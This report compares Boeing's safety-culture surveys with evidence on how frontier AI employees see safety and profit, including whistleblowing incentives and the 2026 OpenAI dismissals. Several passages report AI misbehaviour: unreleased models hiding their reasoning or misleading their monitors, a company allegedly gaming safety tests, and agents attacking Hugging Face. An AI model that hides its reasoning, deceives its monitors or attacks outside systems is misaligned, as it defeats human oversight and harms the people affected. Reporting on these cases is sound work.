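In 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which requires the FAA to assign expert advisers to designees. Boeing's safety chief said in 2022 that every designee now had a direct contact at the agency. The act also required the FAA to write a safety management standard for manufacturers, according to the Senate Commerce Committee. In 2021 Boeing agreed to pay $1.2 million to settle FAA allegations of undue pressure on designees at its South Carolina plant.

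| Survey of Boeing's designees | Who ran it | Responses | Reported undue pressure or interference | Worried about consequences of reporting it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Boeing | More than 520 | 39% | 29% |
| 2019 | Boeing | About 600 | 40.1% | 37.1% |
| 2022 | Integrity Lab, for Boeing | About 710 | 13.9% | 24.1% |

The Spokesman-Review gives 44% instead of 40.1% for interference in 2019. The fall by 2022 is large either way, but the results are not strictly comparable because an outside firm ran the later survey and worked with the FAA on new questions.

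Missing answers add to the uncertainty. About 60% of designees responded in 2019 and 71% in 2022. If none of the people who didn't respond in 2019 had experienced interference, and all of those who didn't respond in 2022 had, the true share would have risen from about 24% to about 39%. Such an extreme pattern is unlikely, so interference probably did become less common.

Fear of retaliation fell much less. In 2022, at least 10% of respondents worried about it without reporting any interference themselves. They may have been thinking of a colleague's experience or of events from years before.

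The FAA's 2021 survey of Boeing employees was less encouraging than Boeing's 2022 survey. Levin reports in *Boeing employees' safety independence is under scrutiny by FAA* that 35% of those the FAA surveyed raised concerns about conflicts of interest and a lack of independence. Employees may have been franker with the regulator than with their employer, but the two surveys asked different questions.

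### The 2024 expert panel

The 2020 act also called for an expert panel to review Boeing's safety culture. Its members came from the FAA, airlines, unions and other aerospace companies. They read more than 4,000 pages of Boeing documents, studied seven surveys and conducted over 250 interviews at six company locations. Their report, which the FAA published in February 2024, described a "disconnect" between senior management and other employees on safety culture. Interviewees, including designees, doubted that Boeing's reporting systems would protect them from retaliation.

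The panel's members later gave Congress one plausible reason for that doubt. Managers who had access to information about safety investigations also decided promotions and transfers, according to ArcaMax's *Boeing workers still scared to raise safety concerns, say FAA-appointed experts*. An employee could trust her manager's intentions and still hesitate to raise a complaint with the person who would decide on her next job.

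A dispute that became public that April shows how hard it is to tell whether such fears are justified. The engineers' union, SPEEA (2024), alleged that two designees received identical negative evaluations after insisting that some engineering work be re-examined. Boeing told Fortune (2024) that its investigators had interviewed more than a dozen witnesses and found no evidence of retaliation. Other designees had to decide whom to believe, as OpenAI's staff did after the dismissals of 2026.

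On 5 January 2024, shortly before the panel reported, a door plug (a section that fills an unused exit) came off a 737 MAX 9 in flight. The panel's report is not an explanation of the accident, because the review was already under way and the panel was not asked to report on any specific incident, according to ABC 17 News' *Aviation safety panel finds Boeing culture included safety 'gaps,' fear of retaliation*. The FAA accepted all 53 of the panel's recommendations, 44 of which were for Boeing alone.

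Boeing surveyed its whole workforce the following year. 67% of respondents were proud to work there, down from 91% in 2013, according to Flying's *Boeing Attempts to Shift Culture After Employee Survey Shows Morale Issues* (2025). Airways reports that 42% had confidence in senior leaders, while most thought their direct managers were effective. This difference resembles the gap the panel described, although pride and confidence can fall for reasons unrelated to safety.

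Boeing (2025) reported more favourable evidence from a 2024 survey, in which the share of designees who could do their FAA work without interference continued to rise. Reports to its internal hotline also rose by 220% between 2023 and 2024, according to Radical Compliance's *Boeing's Report on Speakup Culture*. Employees may have become less afraid or seen more problems, or publicity after the door-plug accident may have reminded them that the hotline existed.

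### The FAA's survey of its own staff

In a survey the FAA commissioned after the crashes, some of the agency's employees said that senior leaders cared too much about the business goals of the companies the FAA regulated. The National Academies' *Emerging Hazards in Commercial Aviation* reports that one FAA safety engineer said junior staff could offer opinions when asked but otherwise had to "sit down and shut up". Congress then required the FAA to survey its aviation safety staff every year.

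Worthington, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *The Development and Implementation of a Safety Culture Survey*, describe the questionnaire that the FAA developed to measure ten traits from an IAEA safety culture model. Employees answer questions about leaders' commitment to safety, competing pressures, resources and workload, and whether people report problems and the organisation fixes them. Worthington and colleagues warn that the survey is fully useful only if the organisation acts on the results.

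This survey is broader than Boeing's questions about undue pressure, and it could show whether a regulator's staff think industry's interests come before the public's. That matters because designees need someone at the FAA who will support them when they refuse an approval.

### Differences from AI companies

Boeing needed the FAA's approval to sell the MAX, while frontier AI companies in the United States need no comparable certificate to release a model. Boeing's own employees did most of the certification work, which narrows the difference. But a Boeing employee designated to do that work has a formal duty to the FAA and a contact there. A safety researcher at an AI company who thinks a launch is premature usually has to persuade the people who want to launch.

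Aircraft engineers also have a long list of known ways an aircraft can fail. Boeing's engineers could rate each MCAS failure from minor to catastrophic and test it in a simulator, but they still misjudged the danger. Dobbe writes that there is no consensus on how to diagnose and eliminate the hazards of new AI systems. An AI researcher who feels rushed may therefore struggle to name the test she should have run, and her manager may easily dismiss her concern as vague.

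Finally, aviation keeps good records of its accidents. Boeing could count the deaths from loss of control over ten years, and investigators traced two crashes to one piece of software. AI companies have few serious accidents to learn from, and linking a later harm to a particular release may be much harder. If 39% of an AI company's safety staff reported undue pressure, the company could not rely on an accident record to find out whether the pressure mattered. It would have to ask the staff which releases and tests they had in mind, and check those directly.

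## What people who work at technology and AI companies report

No frontier AI company appears to have published a validated survey of its own ethical or safety climate. Some may run such surveys and keep the results private, as Boeing did until someone gave its 2016 survey to Congress. The public evidence comes from academic surveys of AI developers in general, surveys by outside groups, and employees' conversations with researchers and journalists, often held anonymously.

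An engineer can tell researchers that she thinks her company rushes its tests, and she may be able to explain how, but one conversation can't show how many of her colleagues agree. A survey can show this only if the researchers know who received the questions and who ignored them, which is hard to find out when employees answer in secret.

### Surveys of AI developers in general

Baldwin, Ghanavati and Wörsdörfer (2025), in *Understanding Ethical Practices in AI*, analysed survey answers collected from 414 people in 43 countries in August and September 2024. They found 276 of them through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and the other 138 through LinkedIn, Reddit and similar forums. They told participants that the survey was about AI practices and didn't mention ethics, so that people who care about ethics would not be more likely to sign up. They also removed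 24 people whose answers seemed to come from an AI model.

Few of the participants do the kind of work that frontier AI companies do. Baldwin and colleagues classified 107 of them as having no experience of AI development. Only 26 were AI researchers, and five were ethicists or lawyers. Most teams built products on existing models instead of training their own. A developer who adds a chatbot to a shop's website may have strong views about her employer, but her job doesn't involve deciding whether to release a frontier model.

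The survey also measured knowledge more than perceived priorities, and people who know the principles of AI ethics may still believe their companies ignore them. Among people with AI development experience, 92.3% were at least somewhat familiar with data protection and the right to privacy as a principle of AI ethics, and 75.7% with democracy and the rule of law.

Software testers and security specialists were, on average, less familiar with most of the ethical principles than product managers were. Testers are among the people most likely to notice a fault before release, so a company that teaches ethics mainly to its managers may be teaching the wrong people. Participants at government bodies and mid-sized companies described firmer ethical frameworks than participants at smaller or less structured workplaces did.

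According to Baldwin and colleagues, Rakova and others found in 2021 that misaligned incentives and a lack of accountability kept developers from acting on ethical principles. In 2022, Vakkuri and others found that many companies struggled to balance ethics with efficiency and business goals, and so gave ethics a lower priority. In a 2025 survey of software developers, a quarter of participants from marginalised groups did not feel empowered to intervene when ethical problems arose.

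Some of these studies are very small. Vakkuri, Kemell and colleagues (2019), in *Ethically Aligned Design of Autonomous Systems*, interviewed six people at five companies that developed AI. All six said it was useful for their organisation to consider ethics, but that their AI development practices didn't do so. One, who worked on medical AI, said their team thought about ethics even less than it otherwise would because strict regulations had already settled most of the questions. Staff at a heavily regulated company might therefore say that nobody there discusses the public interest, even though the rules they follow protect the public quite well.

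For *An Empirical Study on Decision-Making Aspects in Responsible Software Engineering for AI* (2025), Rani, Mohammadi and colleagues interviewed seven practitioners, surveyed 51 and checked their findings with four industry experts. They concluded that companies don't do enough to turn ethical guidelines into everyday engineering practice. They recruited many participants through their own contacts, and only three of the seven interviewees listed AI among their main areas of expertise.

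These studies all found that principles often fail to reach the people who write the code. This could be because managers put revenue first, or because nobody has worked out what "fairness" requires of a particular program. The second would be a problem even at a company that cared only about the public.

### Surveys of frontier AI employees

The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports employees who want to raise concerns about advanced AI, has surveyed employees at frontier AI companies. The Cognitive Revolution's *The AI Whistleblower Initiative*, a podcast interview with AIWI's founder, Karl Koch, includes some results of an early survey. According to the host, Nathan Labenz, most respondents didn't know whether their company had an internal whistleblowing policy, more than 90% couldn't name an organisation that supports whistleblowers, and about half doubted they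 could tell whether something they had seen was a serious cause for concern.

At Boeing, by contrast, nearly all designees in the 2016 survey knew how to report undue pressure, though many still feared the consequences. Employees can't use a reporting channel they don't know about, even if they trust their managers. OpenAI's revised policy on raising concerns, published in January (OpenAI, 2026), may have made more employees aware of such channels.

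Labenz also said that every respondent lacked confidence that regulators would understand their concerns and act on them. How much a unanimous answer proves depends on the number of people who gave it. Suppose AIWI had picked n employees at random, and let p be the true share of all frontier AI employees who lack this confidence. The chance that all n would say so is p multiplied by itself n times, or pⁿ. If we rule out any p that would make this chance smaller than 5%, then

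p ≥ 0.05^(1/n)

With 10 respondents, p could be as low as 74%, but with 100 it could be no lower than 97%. Both calculations assume a random sample, but people who agree to answer a whistleblowing group's questions are probably more worried than average.

The figures also come from a source friendly to AIWI. Labenz has donated to it and helped it raise money. He became interested in its work after he took concerns about OpenAI's safety testing of GPT-4 to the company's board and lost his place in the testing programme. In the interview he described AIWI's early research as conversations with a hundred insiders, but Koch corrected him, saying AIWI had spoken to 170 governance researchers and "some insiders".

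Half of respondents doubted their own judgement, which suggests a reason for silence other than fear. A researcher who sees a strange test result may keep quiet because she thinks she has misread it. A promise not to punish her would make little difference, but it might help a good deal if she could consult an expert in confidence, a service AIWI offers.

AIWI has since developed a new survey with Coventry University, whose ethics board approved it. Anyone who works at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic or Meta may take part. The core questions take five minutes, and an optional extension takes ten more. They cover employees' awareness of concerns, barriers to speaking up, how companies evaluate concerns, and channels for disclosing them. AIWI plans to publish a report, but no results appear to be public yet.

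AIWI has to balance protecting the survey's respondents against checking who they are. Every question is optional, including the one about which company the respondent works for. To keep out impostors, AIWI recruits through channels where it has some idea of people's identities, asks trivia that only an insider would know, and removes contradictory answers. It promises "no metadata collection" but also says that it monitors metadata on how people complete the survey. This may be harmless, such as timing data that can't identify anyone, but a nervous employee could notice the contradiction and decide not to complete the survey.

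Even a large response to the survey would leave some of this report's main questions open. AIWI says it won't compare or rank companies, so readers may not learn whether staff at one trust their managers more than staff at another. The survey's four topics don't include whether profit or the public interest drives decisions, although answers about how companies evaluate concerns could give some indication. AIWI also campaigns for stronger legal protection for AI employees, so publishing the full questionnaire and the number of people invited would make it easier for others to trust the results.

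*AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reports on a 2026 survey of AI workers by Movchan Agency. In it, 82% said they had kept quiet about a concern in an internal meeting because speaking felt professionally risky, and 54% had done so more than once. Asked why, 42% cited fear of an industry blacklist and 40% cited fear of losing equity, the company shares that make up part of their pay. Nearly a quarter thought their company overstated what its AI could do.

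The headline figure covers "safety, capability, or accuracy" concerns, so a salesperson who privately doubted a product demonstration would count alongside a researcher who kept quiet about a dangerous model. The figure may also cover a long period. If people have a 25% chance of keeping quiet about a concern at least once in any given year, and each year is independent, 82% will have done so within six years. That would be worrying, but much less so than if 82% had kept quiet in the past month.

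The value of such a survey depends on how the agency found its respondents and whether they build frontier models or only use them. Without that information, the 82% isn't a sound estimate for OpenAI or Anthropic. The answers about equity are still a reason to ask employees about it at those companies, where one person's shares can be worth a great deal.

### Accounts given in confidence

In March 2024, the company Gladstone AI published a report on the national security risks of advanced AI, commissioned by the US State Department. Gladstone spoke to more than 200 experts, including employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic. *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought, Report Says* (Perrigo, 2024) describes some of the concerns that employees shared privately. One person worried that their company took a "lax approach to safety" because it didn't want to slow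 its work on more powerful systems. Another thought their company couldn't contain an AI as capable as a human, even though it expected to build one soon. An expert with direct knowledge of one company's practices believed that it was gaming its safety tests.

Not all of the 200 experts were employees, so the number doesn't show how widespread these worries were. Gladstone also withheld the companies' names, which protected its sources but meant each company could assume the complaints were about a rival. The four companies did not immediately respond to Perrigo's request for comment.

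Jeremie Harris, Gladstone's chief executive, told Perrigo that some employees were deeply worried about how "the incentives for management translate into key decisions". This bears on whether profit drives decisions, but it is Harris's summary, and "incentives" could mean next quarter's revenue or the prestige of building the first human-level AI. The complaint about a lax approach mentions speed but not money.

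The following year CNBC interviewed more than a dozen AI professionals, some of them former employees of the large companies. According to NBC Los Angeles' *AI research takes a backseat to profits as Silicon Valley prioritizes products*, they described shorter development schedules and a shift from research and safety checks to products that make money. Current and former employees said Meta had sidelined its fundamental research unit in favour of its product group. Some of the other experts had an interest of their own. One, the chief technology officer of a firm that sells safety and security audits of AI models, stood to gain if companies tested more.

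CNBC also cited a February memo in which Google co-founder Sergey Brin urged AI staff to "turbocharge" their work and stop "building nanny products". Written evidence like this is less open to the objection that only unhappy people talk to reporters. Employees could easily take the memo as a sign that speed mattered more than caution, just as factory workers learn priorities from what their supervisors talk about. Brin may have meant only that chatbots should stop refusing harmless requests, which annoys users without making anyone safer.

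In April OpenAI released a model even though some expert testers had said its behaviour felt "off". The company later said the decision was "the wrong call". A tester who had raised the problem would have learned that other considerations could outweigh her judgement, and that OpenAI was willing to admit it afterwards. The admission shows that managers overrode a warning, which anonymous testimony alone could not have established. It does not show whether they did so for money or because they misread the evidence.

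The New York Times spoke to a dozen employees for a September 2026 report on the mood inside AI companies, which appeared shortly after Jacob Coxon publicly resigned from Anthropic and was also carried by The Irish Times. Nine described staff gatherings at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, where many agreed that companies were building AI too quickly. Six said that some workers were urging executives to pause.

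An Anthropic employee responded to Coxon's resignation by writing in a group chat, "It's what we've all been saying". This is good evidence that others there shared Coxon's views, but only weak evidence of how common those views are across Anthropic, because colleagues who share a private chat about AI risk have probably chosen each other partly for their views.

The same report suggests that at least some employees felt able to raise their concerns with senior leaders. Altman told staff at an OpenAI meeting that the company was willing to slow down alongside its rivals, according to two people who were there. Employees who wanted a pause could take this as support, or as an offer OpenAI might never have to act on because it depended on rivals slowing down too.

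### Axios's report and the companies' replies

For an article published on 24 November 2026, Axios interviewed more than two dozen people familiar with internal discussions at OpenAI and Anthropic. They said that some unreleased models had hidden their reasoning or given misleading explanations to the people monitoring them. According to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*, some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Employees were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only.

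Axios reported that some employees at Anthropic and OpenAI feared their leaders would put profit before safety. This is the most direct published evidence that people at the two companies worry about the conflict between profit and the public interest, but second-hand accounts of the article describe the fear differently. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too* reports that employees feared leaders "would prioritise profits over safety". The New Voice of Ukraine's *AI safety concerns spark researcher-management rift over model risks* reports that staff accused management of already putting "the drive to win the tech race" above safety.

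An employee can fear that her managers will give in to commercial pressure next year and still think they have behaved well so far. This fear would have been natural at Anthropic, which had just become a listed company with shareholders to satisfy. If she thinks her managers have already given in, she has much less reason to bring them a new concern.

An executive might want to stay ahead in the AI race because customers pay for the best model, because she sincerely believes the public would be worse off if a less careful company led, or both. An employee who says that the race comes before safety could therefore be describing a company that puts profit first, or one that is trying to serve the public through a strategy he thinks is reckless. The Ethical Climate Questionnaire has no statement about beating competitors, so a survey of a frontier AI company would need to add one.

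OpenAI told Axios that its releases might take longer because of its new safety requirements. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might hold back even if doing so hurt the company. The article included no response from executives to the specific claim about profit, IBTimes UK noted. After Anthropic's stock-market debut, Amodei said that fast development and safety don't necessarily conflict. He promised not to speed up training or deployment until the company was confident enough that its models were safe and under human control, and not to yield to pressure from business or politicians, according to The New Voice of Ukraine.

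Most of these replies are about what the companies may do in future, and a company that put profit first could say the same. Anthropic could point to something more concrete. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* reports that it had delayed pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, for a recent model to strengthen its security. A delay costs money, which counts in Anthropic's favour. But better security also keeps rivals from stealing a valuable model, so a company with no concern for the public might have done the same.

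Axios's sources also disagreed among themselves. Some thought people could keep control of AI even if its abilities grew sharply. A researcher who believes this may support her managers' plans and still care about the public as much as a colleague who wants to stop development. The reported rift between researchers and executives is therefore partly a disagreement about how dangerous the models are. A better test of whether a model is hiding its reasoning could narrow that rift even if nobody's opinion of the executives changed.

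### Fear of AI and distrust of the company

In September 2026 Palisade Research, a nonprofit, published video interviews with 12 people who work or have worked for OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* summarises them. Geoffrey Irving, who worked for OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of human extinction at about 50%. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put it at 10% or more, which he considered absurdly high.

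These interviewees gave their names, so others can judge how much they know and what they stand to gain. Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind encouraged viewers to be suspicious of her because the company pays her. Palisade had recorded 22 interviews and published 12. It found interviewees through its own contacts and acknowledged that safety team members were overrepresented and that people with something to say were more likely to agree to an interview. The only interviewee from Anthropic had already left the company.

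Most of the reported statements are about the danger of AI, not what drives a company's decisions. Nanda said he would leave if he didn't believe his work directly reduced the risks, so he can think the technology might kill everyone and still think his job is worth doing. An engineer elsewhere might think the danger is tiny, but also that her managers would ignore even a large danger for a good quarter's revenue. A survey that asked them only how worried they were about AI would not show what they thought of their employers.

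Irving came closer to criticising the companies' priorities. He told Reuters that they exaggerate how much of the problem is coordination, and that they could stop on their own. That would make the need to keep up with rivals partly an excuse, but if he is wrong, a company that stopped would give up its income and influence without making anyone safer.

In December 2024, the research group AI Impacts surveyed a much larger number of machine-learning researchers about the danger. It published the results in September 2026. On a question about extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment of humanity, the median answer was 10% and the mean was 18%, according to SMARTmania. The mean is higher because some people gave very high numbers. In the group's 2022 survey, the typical respondent gave 5% for a similar question (Fortune, 2026).

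The 2024 survey received responses from 1,489 researchers, about a tenth of those it was sent to. The respondents include academics and people at companies that don't build frontier models. The results show that serious concern is common well beyond the safety teams in Palisade's videos, but they can't show whether respondents trust their employers.

There are fewer published accounts from employees who think their company handles safety well. Nanda's comes fairly close, because he believes his work reduces the risks, and he could hardly believe that if Google DeepMind ignored all of it. Some of Axios's sources were confident that people could solve the control problem. Satisfied employees have little reason to contact a journalist, and a problem that was fixed after a manager listened is less newsworthy. So the shortage of favourable accounts is weak evidence that satisfied employees are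 rare.

### Who answers and who stays silent

Safety staff appear often in this evidence because they know most about the risks. They may also judge their company more harshly than their colleagues do, so even a well-run survey could be misleading if they were more willing to answer it.

Suppose a company has 100 safety staff and 900 other employees. Half the safety staff and 10% of the others think profit usually wins over safety. That is 50 safety staff and 90 others, or 14% of the company. Now suppose 60% of the safety staff answer a survey but only 10% of the others do.

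| | Employees | Think profit wins | Answer the survey | Of those, think profit wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety staff | 100 | 50 | 60 | 30 |
| Everyone else | 900 | 90 | 90 | 9 |
| Total | 1,000 | 140 (14%) | 150 | 39 (26%) |

The survey would show 26%, nearly twice the true share, even though everyone answered honestly. A researcher who knew each respondent's job could correct this by weighting each group by its actual size: 0.1 × 50% + 0.9 × 10% = 14%. The correction may be impossible if respondents can skip the question about their job, as they can in an anonymous survey.

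Weighting also fails if people in the same job differ in their willingness to answer. If worried safety researchers respond more often than contented ones, the 50% will itself be too high. If they respond less often because they fear being identified, it will be too low. Nobody can tell from the answers alone which effect is larger.

Employees in a small field have reason to fear being identified. A description of one failed test can reveal who ran it, because perhaps five people knew about the test. AIWI identified 16 cases between March 2025 and February 2026 in which insiders raised AI safety concerns anonymously through journalists. The count can include only concerns that a journalist published, so it doesn't measure how many employees considered speaking and decided against it.

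Some employees stay quiet to keep their influence. Harris told Perrigo that many of those who confided in Gladstone expected to lose the ability to affect important decisions later if they went public. They may be right, but if all the critics at a company stay quiet for this reason, each may think that hardly anyone else is worried, and managers may think so too.

Some of the people CNBC interviewed asked to stay anonymous because their employers had not authorised them to speak. The same rule applies to colleagues who would like to defend the company, so it can keep favourable views from being published too. Employees who speak with permission probably have favourable views, since a company has little reason to authorise its critics. Published testimony may therefore include too many people with strong opinions in either direction and too few in the middle.

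An internal survey has a different gap because it leaves out everyone who has already quit. If 60 people in a department of 100 rate the company 14 out of 20 for social responsibility and the other 40 rate it 6, the average is 10.8. If 20 of the 40 critics then leave, the average rises to 12, even though nobody has changed their mind and the company treats the public no better. A company that published its scores over several years would also need to publish how many employees left, and ideally give them the same questionnaire as they leave.

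### How the sources rank

The sources below are ranked by how useful they are for learning what employees of frontier AI companies think drives their companies' decisions. The ranking would be different for other purposes; for example, the survey listed last is the best of the group on what ordinary AI developers know about ethics.

| Evidence | People behind it | What it can support |
|---|---|---|
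| Axios, November 2026 | More than two dozen people familiar with discussions at OpenAI and Anthropic | Some staff fear that leaders will put profit before safety |
| New York Times, September 2026 | A dozen employees at several companies | Some staff think development is too fast and tell executives so |
| CNBC, 2025 | More than a dozen AI professionals, some of them former employees | Schedules became tighter, with a memo and a company's admission as partial support |
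| Gladstone, 2024 | More than 200 experts, an unknown share of them employees | Specific complaints existed at unnamed companies |
| Palisade, September 2026 | 12 current and former employees | How some named people see the danger, and why they stay or leave |
| AIWI's early survey | An unknown number of insiders | Ignorance of reporting channels and self-doubt may keep people quiet |
| Movchan, 2026 | AI workers | Fear for careers and equity may keep people quiet |
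| Baldwin and colleagues' survey | 414 people, mostly outside frontier AI | Little about frontier AI companies |

The Axios article comes first because its sources spoke about profit and safety at two named companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, and both had a chance to reply. The article can't be used to estimate what percentage of employees share the sources' views. If the two companies had 10,000 employees between them and all of Axios's sources worked there, 25 sources would be one employee in 400. Most of the other employees might agree with them or think they are wrong.

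AIWI's survey with Coventry University could become the strongest evidence on this subject if enough people answer it. Responses from several hundred verified employees, reported with the number invited and a breakdown by type of job, would provide the first reasonable basis for estimating how common each of these perceptions is. The companies could produce a better survey in a few weeks because they know who works for them and could ask everyone. But an outside firm would have to collect the answers, or the employees with the most to report might be the least willing to respond.

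## When employees raise safety concerns

An employee who notices a danger at work has to decide whether to tell anyone who could act on it. Suppose she thinks there is a probability p that raising her concern will change the outcome, and that the change would be worth V to her. She also sees a probability q of reprisal, such as a lost promotion or dismissal, which would cost her C. On this simple model, she speaks up if

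p × V > q × C

Suppose an employee values getting a safety problem fixed at 100 (V) and would lose 100 (C) if managers punished her for raising it. She puts the chance that they act on her concern (p) at 0.3 and the chance that they punish her (q) at 0.2. Speaking up then has an expected benefit of 30 and an expected loss of 20, so she does it. Later, her company cuts some tests to meet a launch date, and she comes to believe that profit drives its decisions. She now expects managers to reject any concern that would cost money, so p falls to 0.1. She also expects them to treat a critic as an obstacle, so q rises to 0.3. The expected benefit is now 10 and the expected loss is 30, so she keeps quiet, although the danger is as large as before and she cares about it just as much.

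| Situation | Expected value of speaking | Expected cost | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the cut in testing | 0.3 × 100 = 30 | 0.2 × 100 = 20 | Speak |
| After it | 0.1 × 100 = 10 | 0.3 × 100 = 30 | Stay silent |
| After it, with legal protection that cuts the cost of reprisal to 30 | 0.1 × 100 = 10 | 0.3 × 30 = 9 | Speak |
| After it, with a manager who often acts on concerns | 0.35 × 100 = 35 | 0.3 × 100 = 30 | Speak |

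V is the value of the change to the employee, which may be much less than its value to the public. Strangers get most of the benefit if she prevents an accident, but she bears the full burden of losing her job. But she may also feel guilty if she stays silent. If avoiding that guilt is worth 25 to her, she would speak up even in the second row, because 10 plus 25 is more than 30.

In 2001 the management scholars Craig Pinder and Karen Harlos distinguished employees who stay silent out of fear from those who have given up on changing anything. A promise not to punish anyone might persuade a frightened employee to speak up, but it gives a resigned one no reason to do so.

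Fear depends partly on what Amy Edmondson of Harvard Business School calls psychological safety, a team's shared belief that its members can safely take risks such as admitting a mistake or questioning a plan. In her 1999 study of 51 teams at a manufacturing company, teams with more psychological safety were more likely to discuss errors and ask for help. Talking openly may also make a team feel safer.

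### What happened to earlier whistleblowers

In *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, Beri and Baker (2026) studied 30 people who reported wrongdoing between 1978 and 2020, chosen at random from two public lists of notable whistleblowers. At least 43% had feared retaliation, and at least 40% had doubted that anyone would act on their report. Both figures could be as high as 83%, because the records of many cases are incomplete. At least 87% had moral reasons for reporting, which suggests that conscience can lead people to report even when they fear retaliation or doubt that anyone will act.

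Employees' fears about whistleblowing were often justified. Between 57% and 67% of whistleblowers suffered retaliation, and 20–30% lost their jobs unjustly. Whistleblowing harmed the careers of 43–57% and helped those of 17–30%.

The sample probably exaggerates the risk of retaliation, though, because retaliation helps make a case famous. Suppose 1,000 people report wrongdoing and their employers retaliate against 200 of them. If half of those 200 cases become well known, but only a tenth of the other 800 do, a list of well-known cases will contain 100 with retaliation and 80 without. Retaliation would then appear in 56% of the listed cases, although its true rate is 20%. The sample also leaves out people who were too frightened to report.

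AIWI, a nonprofit that supports AI insiders, has reviewed six cases of named people at AI and large technology companies, and says that each led to some change at the company. These cases don't show how likely an employee is to succeed, because AIWI chose its published cases from more than 70, and people are more likely to remember a whistleblower who changed something. AIWI also didn't ask the companies to confirm its accounts.

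Personal outcomes varied considerably. Three of the six founded organisations that work on AI accountability, and one still works for the company they criticised. Lukasz Krupski, who reported safety problems at Tesla, won two legal cases and about £10,000 in compensation but remains unemployed. Timnit Gebru's manager at Google approved her research paper on the risks of AI, but executives blocked its publication and she lost her job. Her case shows that a manager's support may not be enough when senior executives object.

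All six tried to raise their concerns inside the company before they went outside. Half of Beri and Baker's whistleblowers also began internally, but at least 83% eventually reported to an outsider. Under the model, reprisals may be one reason people move from internal to external reporting. Suppose an engineer thinks an internal report has a 0.2 chance of success and a 0.1 chance of reprisal, while going to a journalist has chances of 0.5 and 0.6. If V and C are both 100, she can expect to be 10 better off by reporting internally and 10 worse off by going to the journalist. She reports internally, and the company fires her. If further reprisals could now harm her by only 30, going to the journalist has an expected benefit of 50 and an expected harm of 18, so the firing has given her a reason to go public.

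### OpenAI's exit agreements and the "Right to Warn"

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign agreements not to disparage the company, and those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo refused, risking equity that AIWI puts at about $2 million, or 85% of his family's net worth.

After press coverage, OpenAI said it had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would, even if they hadn't signed its exit papers. According to Portfolio's *Visszavonta vitatott kilépési záradékát az OpenAI* (2024), the company apologised, promised to drop the restriction from its standard papers, and released former employees from it unless the obligation was mutual.

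A company can silence employees with a threat it never carries out, because they can't know in advance that it won't. An employee with $2 million in equity who saw only a 5% chance of losing it by refusing to sign would still face an expected loss of $100,000.

AIWI cites a post on the forum LessWrong saying that the agreements had bound more than 500 former employees and that only five had publicly confirmed their release. But most people released from such an agreement have no reason to announce it, so the low number of confirmations doesn't show that the others remained bound.

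In June 2024, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They objected that broad confidentiality terms kept them from speaking freely about the risks (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*). Ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal conduct, but many of the risks that worried the signatories came from conduct that was legal.

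The signatories asked AI companies to stop using agreements that forbid criticism over risks, to support open criticism, and to let employees raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and an independent organisation. They also asked companies not to retaliate against anyone who publicly shared confidential information about risks after other channels had failed.

OpenAI's change to its exit papers met part of the first request, and California has since passed a law that protects some AI employees. The request about confidential information is harder for a company to accept, because each employee would have to judge when the other channels had failed. Two years later, OpenAI dismissed three of its safety researchers at the end of a dispute over confidential information.

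### The dismissals of October 2026

Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang lost their jobs at OpenAI around the beginning of October 2026. The fullest account of both sides is a Wall Street Journal report, which Hindustan Times published as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*.

The dispute grew out of a disagreement about how AI models should reason. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and people can read this "chain of thought" for signs of misbehaviour. Balesni and Korbak had led a 2025 paper on the value of preserving it. In the summer of 2026 they worried about new designs that would let a model reason for longer while writing down less. Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research, proposed that companies avoid these designs. Balesni and others at OpenAI wrote a similar proposal. Balesni said OpenAI had authorised him to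 discuss it with Greenblatt, and that he removed company secrets before sharing it.

Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the July attack on Hugging Face, and METR had hired Greenblatt to help with it. The two communicated through OpenAI's internal Slack and through Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

On 1 September, the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI began investigating the leak. Its security team asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones, and found that some of them had set their Signal chats with Greenblatt to delete messages automatically. A week later, OpenAI fired all three. Greenblatt denies leaking confidential information to The Information.

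| | The researchers' account | OpenAI's account |
|---|---|---|
| Reason for the dismissals | A pretext to punish them for speaking about safety or working with outsiders | Repeated violations of policies on sensitive information |
| Confidential information | They never shared any outside the company | They mishandled it, in ways that went beyond their work with an outside evaluator |
| Signal | Disappearing messages are a basic security practice | Signal was not approved, but its use was not the only reason |
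| Wang's access to an executive's email | OpenAI gave this as the reason for firing her; she had opened one sensitive email by mistake and reported it | The access itself was not a problem |
| Explanation given | Nothing in writing | The company generally keeps employment matters private |

Both sides agree that the three researchers had openly raised safety concerns. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reprints a statement in which OpenAI's research leaders praised them for doing so. The leaders wrote that the company had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. They also wrote that its investigation had found a breach of trust "beyond what's outlined in the letter" the researchers had published, but didn't say what the breach was.

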